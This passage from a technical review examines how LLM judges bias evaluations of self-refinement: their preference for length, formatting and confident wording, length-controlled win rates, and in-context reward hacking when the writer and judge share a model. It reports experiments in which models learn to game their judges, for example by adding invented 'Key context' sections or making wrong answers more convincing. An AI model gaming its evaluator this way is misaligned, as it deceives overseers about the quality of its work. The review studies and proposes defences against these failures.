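Over two rounds, the preference-trained model's answers grew by 36% and its win rate rose by 13.8 points. With length controlled, its win rate fell by 0.7 points. The correction reduces the first round's gain from 12.2 points to 2.9 and leaves a loss of 3.6 in the second. With 805 instructions, changes of about three points could be due to chance, but it is clear enough that the raw gains mostly disappear when length is controlled. The same happens with the fine-tuned model, which has a raw gain of 6.1 points and a controlled gain of 0.5.

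These models may have learned to lengthen their answers during training. Zhang and colleagues selected the training examples with a reward model, which they observe tends to favour longer answers. The original model, which was guided only by prompts, neither lengthened its answers nor improved them. When the larger Qwen model did the refining, the controlled win rate rose by 9.7 points and the text became slightly shorter. This shows that revision can improve a score without adding length, although it isn't self-refinement, since a stronger model made the corrections.

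In a later stage, Zhang and colleagues trained the model to criticise and revise within a single response, then trained it further on pairs in which the higher-scoring answer was also shorter. With the further training, average length fell from 2,687 characters to 1,989. The raw win rate fell from 51.0% to 49.0% but the controlled win rate rose from 42.5% to 51.4%, so anyone choosing between the two versions by raw win rate would have kept the wordier one.

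The criteria in the feedback prompt also affect length. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used one model both to refine answers and to decide whether each rewrite was better, with conciseness among the criteria. The loop cut the average length of deliberately long-winded answers by 52%, though those answers had plenty to cut. In one example from the paper, the same kind of refinement without a judge to stop it makes an answer steadily wordier.

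Cayir and colleagues also report that GPT-4 preferred their refined answers to the best of ten fresh ones 98.4% of the time. A preference this strong is a reason to compare the lengths of the two sets of answers, but they give no length-adjusted figure.

### How much of the preference comes from the judge

People often prefer longer answers too, so counting how often a judge picks the longer one doesn't measure bias. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, human annotators chose the better answer or called a tie. Twelve language models then judged the same pairs, with the answers shown in both orders.

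On average, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. The judges' average was 14.9 points above an even split and the human average was 10.2 points above, so people share about two thirds of the judges' preference for length.

The gap depends heavily on how much the lengths differ. When rating overall quality, judges chose the longer answer 0.2 points less often than people did if the lengths were within 25% of each other, but 9.1 points more often if one answer was at least twice as long as the other. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, two rounds of refinement made the text 36% longer, which falls between these cases. If the text kept growing at that rate, it would be about 85% longer after four rounds, so a loop that runs to its limit is more exposed to the bias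 than a single rewrite.

Judges' extra preference for length also varied by criterion, from 1.4 points for relevance to 6.5 for naturalness. The high figure for naturalness is a problem for evaluating self-refinement, because its largest reported gains are in style. The gap was between 7.5 and 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but close to zero in Hindi and Yoruba once Mikhailov and colleagues excluded three judges that often failed to give a usable verdict.

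They caution that length and content vary together in these pairs, so the figures don't isolate the effect of extra words. Only one annotator gave a preference for each pair, which a second person then reviewed. The two answers in a pair also come from different models, whereas a draft and its rewrite usually share most of their content. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a judge comparing such similar texts would rely more on length or detect padding more easily.

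Questions with known answers allow a stricter test, because the longer answer can be the wrong one. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, built 1,610 such comparisons for judges that read both text and images. Some pair a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and others do the reverse. They report length bias in small models and in larger commercial ones. In the hardest pairs, the correct answer only states the result, while the wrong one includes a full chain of reasoning. Those pairs measure more than length bias, because a judge that can't solve the problem has some reason to choose the answer that shows its reasoning.

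Some newer judges have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a model expand them to an average of 477 words while keeping them correct. They then checked how often five reward models scored the correct answer above an incorrect one of ordinary length. An older model favoured the expanded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long text, penalised them and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Such a judge would underrate a rewrite that was longer for good reasons. It's therefore safer to measure a judge's length bias than to assume its direction.

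### Formatting, confidence and labels

Rewriting often changes an answer's appearance as well as its length. Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes an experiment close to a polish-only rewrite. Su had GPT-4o add headings, bullet points and structure to answers to factual questions without changing the answers themselves. GPT-4o then graded the new versions against the correct answers, as it had the originals.

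For Qwen3-4B, a small model, the share of answers marked correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 24.0% to 31.3% on HotpotQA. Models that had not already learned to exploit the judge gained between 7 and 13 points, and a different reformatter, GPT-5, produced gains of up to 17 points. The judge always had the correct answer in its prompt, so open-ended writing, which has no correct answer to check against, may be even more vulnerable.

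One weakness of the experiment is that Su doesn't report how often the reformatted responses contained the correct answer. If the reformatter also fixed some mistakes, part of the gain was real, and a stronger reformatter should produce a larger gain, as GPT-5 did.

The accident that prompted the post is better evidence of the bias. During training with GPT-4o as the judge, one version of Qwen3-4B came to produce long answers with headings, bold text and invented "Key context" sections. The judge marked 31.3% of its SimpleQA answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. Across five runs of the judge, the score had a standard deviation of under one point. Repeating a judgement reduces random error but not errors the judge makes every time.

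Judges also favor confident wording. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and found that the reward models' accuracy at choosing those answers fell by an average of 22.6%. A rewrite could score higher just by deleting such phrases, even when the doubt was justified. Feedback to write more clearly or directly may well encourage this.

Labels can sway a judge even when the text stays the same. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and labeled one answer in each pair as from 2025 and the other as from 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labeled 1950. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices shifted by 16 percentage points in the same test. The dates did not appear in either model's stated reasons.

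The experiment didn't include labels such as "draft" and "revised", but they could plausibly have the same effect, so evaluators should remove them. Evaluators also can't rely on the judge's explanations to reveal a bias, because a judge that chose an answer for its length may cite its clarity or completeness instead.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed the correction behind the controlled win rates in the table above. It estimates what the judge would have preferred if the two answers had been the same length. The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero at a win rate of 50% and positive above it. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, the regression is

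log-odds of a win = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ

The terms are:

- θₘ − θ_b, the general advantage of the model over the baseline;
- Δ, the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s, the standard deviation of that difference;
- φ, the strength of the judge's response to length for this pair of models;
- γₓ, how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b, how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

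The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and two gives 0.96. After fitting the regression to the judge's choices, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log-odds for each instruction back to a probability, and average the results. The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate, since a model scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%.

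To see how easily the benchmark could be manipulated through length, they asked the same models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. All win rates are percentages against GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
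| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by as much as 41.4 points. The correction reduced that range to 9.7 points and nearly eliminated Mixtral's. It worked less well for some other models. The gap in win rate between GPT-4's concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. In log-odds, the correction removed about 78% of the range for GPT-4 Turbo but only about 42% for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The remaining differences could be bias that the regression missed, or the detailed answers could really have been more useful.

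The correction brings the benchmark closer to human opinion. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). It also comes from ranking different models, so it doesn't directly show that the correction works for comparing a draft with its rewrite. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may also be swayed by length and formatting.

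### A worked adjustment

Suppose a judge prefers the refined version in 70% of comparisons. The log-odds are

ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

Suppose also that the refined versions are longer by one standard deviation and that φ is 0.79. The length term is then 0.79 × 0.76 = 0.60, and subtracting it leaves 0.25. Converting back gives

1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)) = 0.56

The adjusted win rate is about 56%, so the margin above 50% falls from 20 points to 6. The real method adjusts for each instruction before averaging, but the arithmetic is the same.

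This result assumes that all of the judge's response to length is bias. If half of it reflects useful content in the extra text, only 0.30 should be subtracted, and the adjusted win rate is about 63%. If all of it does, the original 70% needs no adjustment. The regression alone can't show which of these values is right, because its only inputs are the lengths and the judge's choices. Reporting both 70% and 56% is more informative than reporting either alone, though the fair figure lies between them only if the regression's estimate of the effect of length is correct.

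That estimate is harder to make for refinement than for a leaderboard. The regression separates quality from length by comparing instructions where the lengths differ a lot with instructions where they hardly differ. If refinement lengthens every answer by a similar amount, very few pairs have equal lengths, and the adjusted figure is an extrapolation. The fitting procedure also keeps φ slightly smaller, so when the effects of quality and length can't be separated, the regression tends to attribute them to the model's quality and would correct too little for length.

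A regression that controls for length can also correct too much. A good reviser adds the most to drafts that left the most out, and those answers improve the most. The longest rewrites would then win most often because they improved the most, but the regression would attribute some of their wins to length.

Dubois and colleagues kept φ small to make the controlled win rate harder to game. If a developer cuts off a model's bad answers after a few characters and leaves its good ones alone, the regression can wrongly attribute the losses to shortness. Truncating GPT-4's answers this way produced a raw win rate of 3.7% but a controlled one of 25.9%. Restricting φ lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one. A refinement loop could cause the same error unintentionally if it sometimes ran out of tokens and returned an unfinished answer.

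### Correcting for length can increase other biases

Removing a judge's preference for length leaves its other preferences in place. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrate the problem in training. They used reinforcement learning to make a small Llama model score well with a reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

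They ran the training four times each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift, rather than the rest of the training.

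A standard test of the corrected reward model would miss this because it uses a fixed collection of answers, written before any optimisation against the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can produce identical results on a fixed collection whether it works, moves the bias to another feature or lowers real quality. They surveyed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend testing on answers produced after optimisation against the corrected reward, and tracking confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as length.

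When scores are controlled for length, a self-refinement loop may start adding headings or a more assertive tone instead of length. This can happen if the corrected score influences what the system produces, for example by determining which version to keep or when to stop. It can also happen more slowly if developers adjust their prompts until the controlled win rate rises. Applying length control to finished answers doesn't change those answers, so it can't cause this shift by itself.

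This check would be useful for the answers from Zhang and colleagues' last training stage, which were shorter and scored better. The length-controlled win rate rose to 51.4%, so the gain didn't depend on length, but this rate doesn't measure whether the answers also became more confident.

### Alternatives to regression

Two simpler adjustments also use only lengths and verdicts. One divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. The other averages the win rate separately over the pairs where the model's answer is longer and those where it is shorter, then combines the two averages. Dubois and colleagues compared both with their regression:

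| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Relative variation across concise, standard and detailed prompts | Points gained by cutting off bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Dividing by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Averaging longer and shorter pairs separately | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Regression does best on the first two measures. Separate averaging works especially poorly for refinement because nearly all the rewrites may be longer than their drafts. The average for shorter rewrites would then depend on a few unusual cases but still count for half of the result.

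**Equal-length rewriting** makes the texts the same length before the judge sees them. An evaluator could have a model pad the first draft to the length of the refined version without adding information. Suppose the refined version beats the original draft 70% of the time but beats the padded draft only 58%. Length alone then seems to account for 12 of the 20 percentage points above 50%. If the padding also made the draft worse to read, even 58% overstates the benefit of refinement.

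The evaluator could also shorten the refined version to the length of the draft. This tests whether its best points survive when space is limited, but it may remove content that made the refinement worthwhile. Shortening or padding a text also revises it again and can introduce a new style. Passing both texts through the same rewriting model would reduce that problem, but someone still has to check that the facts are unchanged. Fein and colleagues could check this reliably because their mathematics problems had verifiable answers.

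**Length limits** are easier to apply because they only require an instruction to the writer. The drafting and rewriting prompts should have the same limit, or the two steps will again have different instructions. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), a study of methods for controlling verbosity, found that requests for brevity worked inconsistently across models, and that fixed word budgets could lengthen answers that were already short. Making the model more likely to stop early often cut answers off in mid-sentence, yet these answers still passed an automatic test of similarity to the originals. Evaluators therefore need to measure the actual lengths and check for unfinished text.

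A length penalty during training is a softer limit. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticise and revise their answers, with a small penalty that starts at 512 tokens and grows steadily after that. This leaves room for useful additions, but Lamparth and colleagues' results are a reason to check what else such a penalty changes.

**Checklist scoring** measures whether a text meets specific requirements, so padding doesn't raise the score unless it happens to meet one. On *RefineBench*, which uses checklists, unaided refinement improved scores by almost nothing, and models that continued for more rounds did not necessarily score higher. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, raw win rates rose. This difference is consistent with preference judges favoring longer text, but the models and tasks differ too much for a direct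 comparison.

A checklist still gives useful length the credit that regression might wrongly remove. Its main disadvantage is that it only rewards what its writer thought to include. A rewrite that improves the style, such as with better rhythm or a sharper opening, may therefore gain no points.

*From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a related method in which a judge scores only the "key parts" extracted from each answer, to reduce length bias. With this scoring, refinement gave reliable gains only for larger models. The paper suggests that the extraction may have hidden some improvements, and that comparing answers with a single reference can penalise a correct answer that takes a different approach.

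Asking a judge narrower questions doesn't always make it more accurate. When Mikhailov and colleagues asked about each criterion in a separate call, the judges' agreement with people hardly changed on average, and it fell when the judges also had to give reasons. Su had more success with a simpler prompt. After the formatting incident, Su replaced the long marking instructions with five lines that asked only whether an answer meant the same as the correct one, and saw no further exploitation in many later training runs. In the post, Su doesn't say whether the new judge would pass the reformatting test.

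## Judges that share a model or a context with the writer

A judge's preference for length is well known, so evaluators can measure and correct for it. A judge will also have preferences that nobody has thought to measure, and a refinement loop can end up satisfying those too if the same judge writes the feedback and scores the rewrite.

### Why the judge that guided a revision can't measure it

Suppose a judge overrates dramatic adjectives. Its feedback on a plain essay asks for more vivid language, the writer adds some, and the judge raises the score. The higher score shows that the writer followed the feedback, but not that the feedback was good.

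Let q be the real improvement in quality, as careful readers would rate it, and b the extra gain that comes from satisfying the judge's mistaken preferences. Another judge may share some of those mistakes, and s is the share it has in common with the first. Then

gain according to the guiding judge = q + b

gain according to another judge = q + s·b

If q is 0.3 points and b is 1.2, the guiding judge's scores rise by 1.5 points. Scores from a judge that shares half of the guiding judge's mistakes rise by 0.9, and scores from one that shares none rise by 0.3. Scoring the text again with the guiding judge would not remove b.

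In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case in-context reward hacking. The judge's scores rise while human ratings of quality stay flat or fall. Reward hacking usually happens in training, when a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. Here the model's weights never change, and the whole process takes place in its prompts.

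### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues looked for this in 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One copy of a model acted as the judge and another as the writer. The judge scored the essay and suggested changes, the writer rewrote it, and the two repeated this for five rounds. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in the other.

The rubric's four items were grammar and punctuation, depth, details, and style. The judge scored each item from 1 to 10 and also gave an overall score. The writer, the judge and the human raters all used this rubric, so different criteria can't explain a disagreement between the judge and the humans.

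The 23 human annotators were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three annotators rated each essay. No annotator saw two versions from the same run, so none could reward an essay for having improved.

The experiment also included an "offline" judge, which was the same model with the same instructions. It saw one essay at a time, without the earlier conversation, and its scores did not influence the rewrites. Its scores therefore separate the effect of sharing a model from that of sharing a context.

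With GPT-3.5, the guiding judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The guiding judge's scores then rose and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout.

The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Its scores still looked inflated, especially in the middle rounds, but the human scores also rose towards the end. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models from one company are not much evidence for that.

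With GPT-3.5, both the judge and the humans found that only grammar and punctuation kept improving. On the other three items, the human scores levelled off after one rewrite or fell in the last few rounds. That is plausible because a model and a reader mostly agree on what a grammatical error is, while a judge has much more room to be wrong about "depth".

### The effect of a shared history

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. With GPT-3.5, the gap between the guiding judge and the humans depended on whether the two roles saw the same amount:

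| Rounds the writer sees | Rounds the judge sees | Gap between judge and humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Clear, and larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

The gap appeared when both roles saw one round but not when one of them saw three, so a long history can't be the whole cause. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing the same history matters more than its length. But each setting had only 23 essays, so there could be a real gap even where none was statistically significant.

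One run from the paper's appendix shows how a judge can come to reward its own suggestions. The essay is about a student whose team skipped a rehearsal. The judge gave these scores, with originality as a separate item:

| Version | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Grammar and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| First rewrite | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Second rewrite | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
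| Third rewrite | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The feedback on the first rewrite included a request to explore how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style. The writer reworded the opening paragraph (the rain became "torrential") and added two sentences at the end stating that the experience shaped the student's understanding of leadership and influenced their leadership style. The five paragraphs in between stayed the same. The judge then praised the essay for showing how the incident had done both, and raised its score for depth from 7 to 9.

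The original ended with a joke about the team's success, and the two new sentences come after it. I guess that many readers would prefer to end on the joke, but the appendix doesn't include human scores for this essay.

The third rewrite is identical to the second, but the judge scored it one point lower for depth and two points lower for details. The first paragraph of its feedback was also an exact copy of its previous feedback, which suggests that it was partly continuing the conversation rather than evaluating the essay afresh.

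Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge rely on the same faulty shortcuts because they are the same model, so the text drifts towards something that both misjudge. The offline judge's scores don't fit this explanation well. If the essays themselves had misled GPT-3.5, the offline copy should have overrated them too. The conversation seems more likely to have misled the judge, since it contained the judge's earlier feedback and the changes the writer made in response.

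### Self-bias over ten rounds

A fresh context may not always be enough. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found growing inflation even though their judge saw only the task and the current version. They ran ten rounds of refinement on translation, constrained generation and mathematics, with six models that each scored their own work. They define self-bias as

bias = average of (the model's score for its own output − the true score)

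For translation, a perfect text scores 0, each minor error costs one point and each major error costs five, down to a minimum of −25. The "true" score mostly came from BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference version. For translations from Yoruba into English, a graduate student also marked 50 outputs from the start and 50 from the end for each of three models. Measured against the student's marks, the bias was:

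| Model | Before refinement | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student who rated the translations found no measurable improvement in quality. But GPT-4 gave its own translations better marks, and its bias grew by 6.5 points as a result, more than the penalty for a major error. The human evidence is thin because one person rated all 300 translations in six hours, or at most 72 seconds per translation. However, BLEURT also showed no improvement.

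In one example, the source describes mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's first translation reversed this, describing rats "without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Two rounds later, GPT-4 had changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but the meaning was still reversed. The human score was −11 both times, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0, a perfect mark.

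According to another automatic measure, refinement made the translations more fluent and easier to understand, but GPT-4 was supposed to be assessing their accuracy.

A fresh context protected Pan and colleagues' offline judge but not this one, probably for two reasons. First, Xu and colleagues kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, which tends to keep versions that the model overrates, whereas the offline essay judge did not select anything. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect without any revision when LLaMA2-7B picked the best of several translations by its own score. Its bias rose from 8.75 with one sample to 20.9 with 32. Second, a model that misreads a Yoruba sentence when translating it will probably misread it again when checking the translation.

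### Self-preference and deserved preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output higher than other judges or people do. The comparison is needed because that output may really be better. A judge that picks its own model's answers 70% of the time shows little self-preference if people pick them 65% of the time.

Xu and colleagues' bias score doesn't isolate self-preference, since a judge that scores every writer generously would also get a high bias score. They came closer with a further test, in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each reworded 100 English translations from a separate translation system without trying to improve them. Before the rewording, GPT-4 and Gemini scored the translations too low compared with BLEURT. Afterward, the bias of all three models increased, because BLEURT's scores fell while the models' own scores rose.

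This suggests that the models favoured text in their own style. But BLEURT compares wording with a reference, so it may have penalised some harmless changes.

Mikhailov and colleagues used a stricter comparison, checking whether judges favoured answers from their own model family more than human annotators and unrelated judges did on the same pairs. They found self-preference in nine of twelve combinations of a judge and a related writer, and it was strongest for overall quality and naturalness.

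But self-preference may not favour refinement. In Madaan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 compared its own drafts with its own rewrites, so self-preference would favour the rewrite only if revision made the text more typical of the model. The rewording test suggests that this can happen, but it started with another system's text, which was less like the model's style to begin with.

Self-preference is a more direct problem when the starting text comes from a person or another model. In Madaan and colleagues' code readability task, for example, GPT-4 scored its own rewrites of programs it hadn't written.

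### Knowing that a text is a revision

A judge may also score a text differently because its context shows that the text is a revision. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) calls this refinement-aware bias and warns that a refined answer may score higher without being much better. It also notes that there is little research on the problem.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes a test in which a model polishes an answer to make it "better and more complete". Because polishing changes the words, isolating the effect of labeling an answer as polished requires showing a judge the same text with and without the label.

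Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, did this with 20 fixed texts and eight judges, collecting about 185,000 usable scores. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

- the text with no notes;
- the text with a note that it was a revision;
- the text with that note, an attempt number and an earlier score.

The earlier scores were random numbers below the pass mark of 4, so they contained no information about the text. Adding the full set of notes lowered the average score by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

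Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4.1's scores for one piece of creative writing. The average was 5.00 with no notes, 4.80 with only the revision label and 4.36 with the full set of notes. The label lowered the score, which is the opposite of what the survey warns about. They chose this text because its effect was large, so the result doesn't show what a revision label usually does.

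### Seeing an earlier score

Anchoring is the tendency to let a number seen earlier influence a new estimate. In the creative writing example, earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect. GPT-4.1 may have been responding to the fact that an earlier attempt had failed, rather than to the score. On a different text, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 points.

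A judge that scores the first draft with no notes and then sees that draft's failing score when scoring the rewrite may mark the rewrite down unfairly. This could make refinement look worse than it is. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, where the judge could see its own earlier scores, its scores were too high instead. Perhaps high earlier scores pull new ones up, but Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only failing scores. Their notes with a score also included an attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole effect.

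Seeing an earlier verdict can also lead a judge to repeat mistakes. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify 222 commercial messages that an older system had labelled wrongly. It chose the right label 21.6% of the time when the prompt left out the old label, and 11.3% when the prompt included it.

Telling the judge to ignore the notes gave mixed results. For one summary, the notes lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points with the usual prompt and by 0.46 with the instruction to ignore them. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. But on messages that the older system had labelled correctly, the instruction removed the average loss of accuracy from seeing a wrong label. Leaving the notes out is simpler and more reliable than telling the judge to ignore them.

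### Judges shown an answer without a reference

A judge can be misled by the answer itself, even when it sees no history. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied judges that see a question and a proposed answer but not the correct answer. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted.

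Over two rounds of training, the model learned to make its wrong answers more convincing. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that was correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

These answers also misled judges from other developers. A Llama judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's rose from 76% to 92%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

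The Qwen judge accepted fewer wrong answers when it had to write its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the result, but 1.2% when it had to write its own answer first. It could see the proposed answer in both cases. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues found that judges are easily influenced by the response they are assessing, and suggested a similar method in which the judge uses its own answer as a reference.

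There are several reasons for caution in applying Zhou's results to self-refinement. The main experiment changed the model's weights, which self-refinement doesn't do. Zhou also kept the writer's accuracy low on purpose by making it answer without its usual reasoning. That matters because the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy has a limit:

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

The gap can't exceed the percentage of answers that are wrong, so it can be as large as 79.1 points when 20.9% of answers are correct. In a run where the model reasoned normally and started at 83.6% correct, the limit was 16.4 points and the gap was 8.6.

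Zhou tested best-of-n, without training, on 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the same model picked the one it judged best. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the real one. With 16 to choose from, it was 59 points above, although the real pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

So the problem can appear without training. But this experiment tested selection, and no model rewrote anything in response to feedback. The finding applies most directly to loops that keep the version their own judge scores highest. It gives less reason to distrust a loop that returns its last rewrite, as long as a separate judge scores that rewrite.

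Committing to an answer first also helped less on the programming problems. It reduced the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an 8B judge, but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 for the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. In self-refinement, a judge that is the same model as the writer may well repeat the writer's mistake and then approve it. The method also requires answers that can match exactly, so Zhou leaves open-ended text to future work.

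### What each remedy fixes

Using **a judge from another model family** should remove mistakes specific to the writer's model, but it won't remove those that different models share, as Zhou's results show. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence of shared mistakes. They searched for biases by having a model rewrite the worse of two answers in ways that might appeal to a judge, while keeping it wrong. They then used ten biases found in a small Qwen model to build a set of 1,178 difficult comparisons.

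GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of these comparisons, compared with 36.7% in the original benchmark. The error rate of Doubao-Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model, rose only from 11.9% to 20.4%. These rates overstate how often such rewrites succeed, because the set includes only comparisons that had already fooled a larger Qwen model twice. They still show that rewrites that fool one model can mislead another, and that some judges are much less susceptible.

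*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives more reason to change the judge. In that training study, large gains according to a weak judge did not carry over to a panel of three strong judges from different families. But strong judges still preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model. A new judge therefore can't make up for criteria that the rubric leaves out. The same problem could arise in self-refinement if the final judge reuses the criteria from the feedback prompt.

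Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In Mikhailov and colleagues' benchmark, a majority vote among the top five judges agreed with people 68.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the best single judge. Pan and colleagues always used the same model as writer and judge, so their experiment can't show how much a judge from a different model family would have helped.

**A fresh context** removes the conversation, including the judge's earlier scores and feedback. It takes little effort, and in the essay experiment it was enough to bring GPT-3.5's scores close to the human scores. It doesn't prevent mistakes the model would make in any context, such as misreading a Yoruba sentence.

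Even when the labels are hidden, a judge may still recognise the revision by its writing. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced harmful self-preference. When the researchers removed more of the stylistic clues, the self-preference returned, because judges could still recognise their own answers by the opinions in them. A draft and its rewrite usually express the same opinions, so style is probably the more important clue when a judge compares them.

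**Random order** deals with a judge's preference for whichever answer it sees first, which Mikhailov and colleagues also found. Suppose a judge simply picks the first answer in 30% of comparisons and otherwise has no preference. If the refined text always comes first, its win rate is 65%. Randomising the order brings this back to 50%. But the careless choices remain and can hide a real difference. If the judge prefers the refined text in 80% of the comparisons it makes properly, the measured win rate is

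0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

**Human raters** don't share the model's context and are less likely to make the same mistakes. In the essay experiment, their scores revealed a drop in quality that the guiding judge's scores did not. They are slower and more expensive, and they have their own preferences, such as for longer answers. They also need enough information to check the work. Someone who read only the English translations in Xu and colleagues' experiment might have preferred the refined versions for their fluency, not knowing the meaning was still wrong.

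## Designing a fair test of refinement

Suppose a model replies by email to people who ask for advice, such as a tenant whose landlord is keeping a deposit or an employee whose colleague takes credit for shared work. Its developers want to know whether refining the replies is worthwhile. These emails make a useful test because they depend on tone, where refinement's reported gains are largest, but also contain facts that an expert can check.

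A rewrite might beat its draft for any of several reasons. To tell them apart, the developers need several groups of emails, or arms, that answer the same requests, with each group written in a different way.

### The five arms

The drafting prompt lists every criterion that the feedback prompt will use. The email should answer the question, get the facts right, suggest a next step, sound kind and stay under 250 words. The arms are:

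- a single draft, written once from these complete instructions;
- a refined email, for which the model writes feedback on that draft and rewrites it, twice;
- a plain rewrite, for which the model rewrites the same draft twice with the criteria in front of it but no feedback;
- a swapped-feedback rewrite, for which the model rewrites the same draft twice using feedback on a different draft that answered the same request;
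- the best of n fresh drafts from the complete instructions, with n set so that writing and selecting them costs as much as refinement.

| If the refined email beats | it removes the explanation that |
|---|---|
| the single draft | the first prompt left out some of the criteria |
| the plain rewrite | any second attempt would have helped as much |
| the swapped-feedback rewrite | any detailed notes on the topic would have helped as much |
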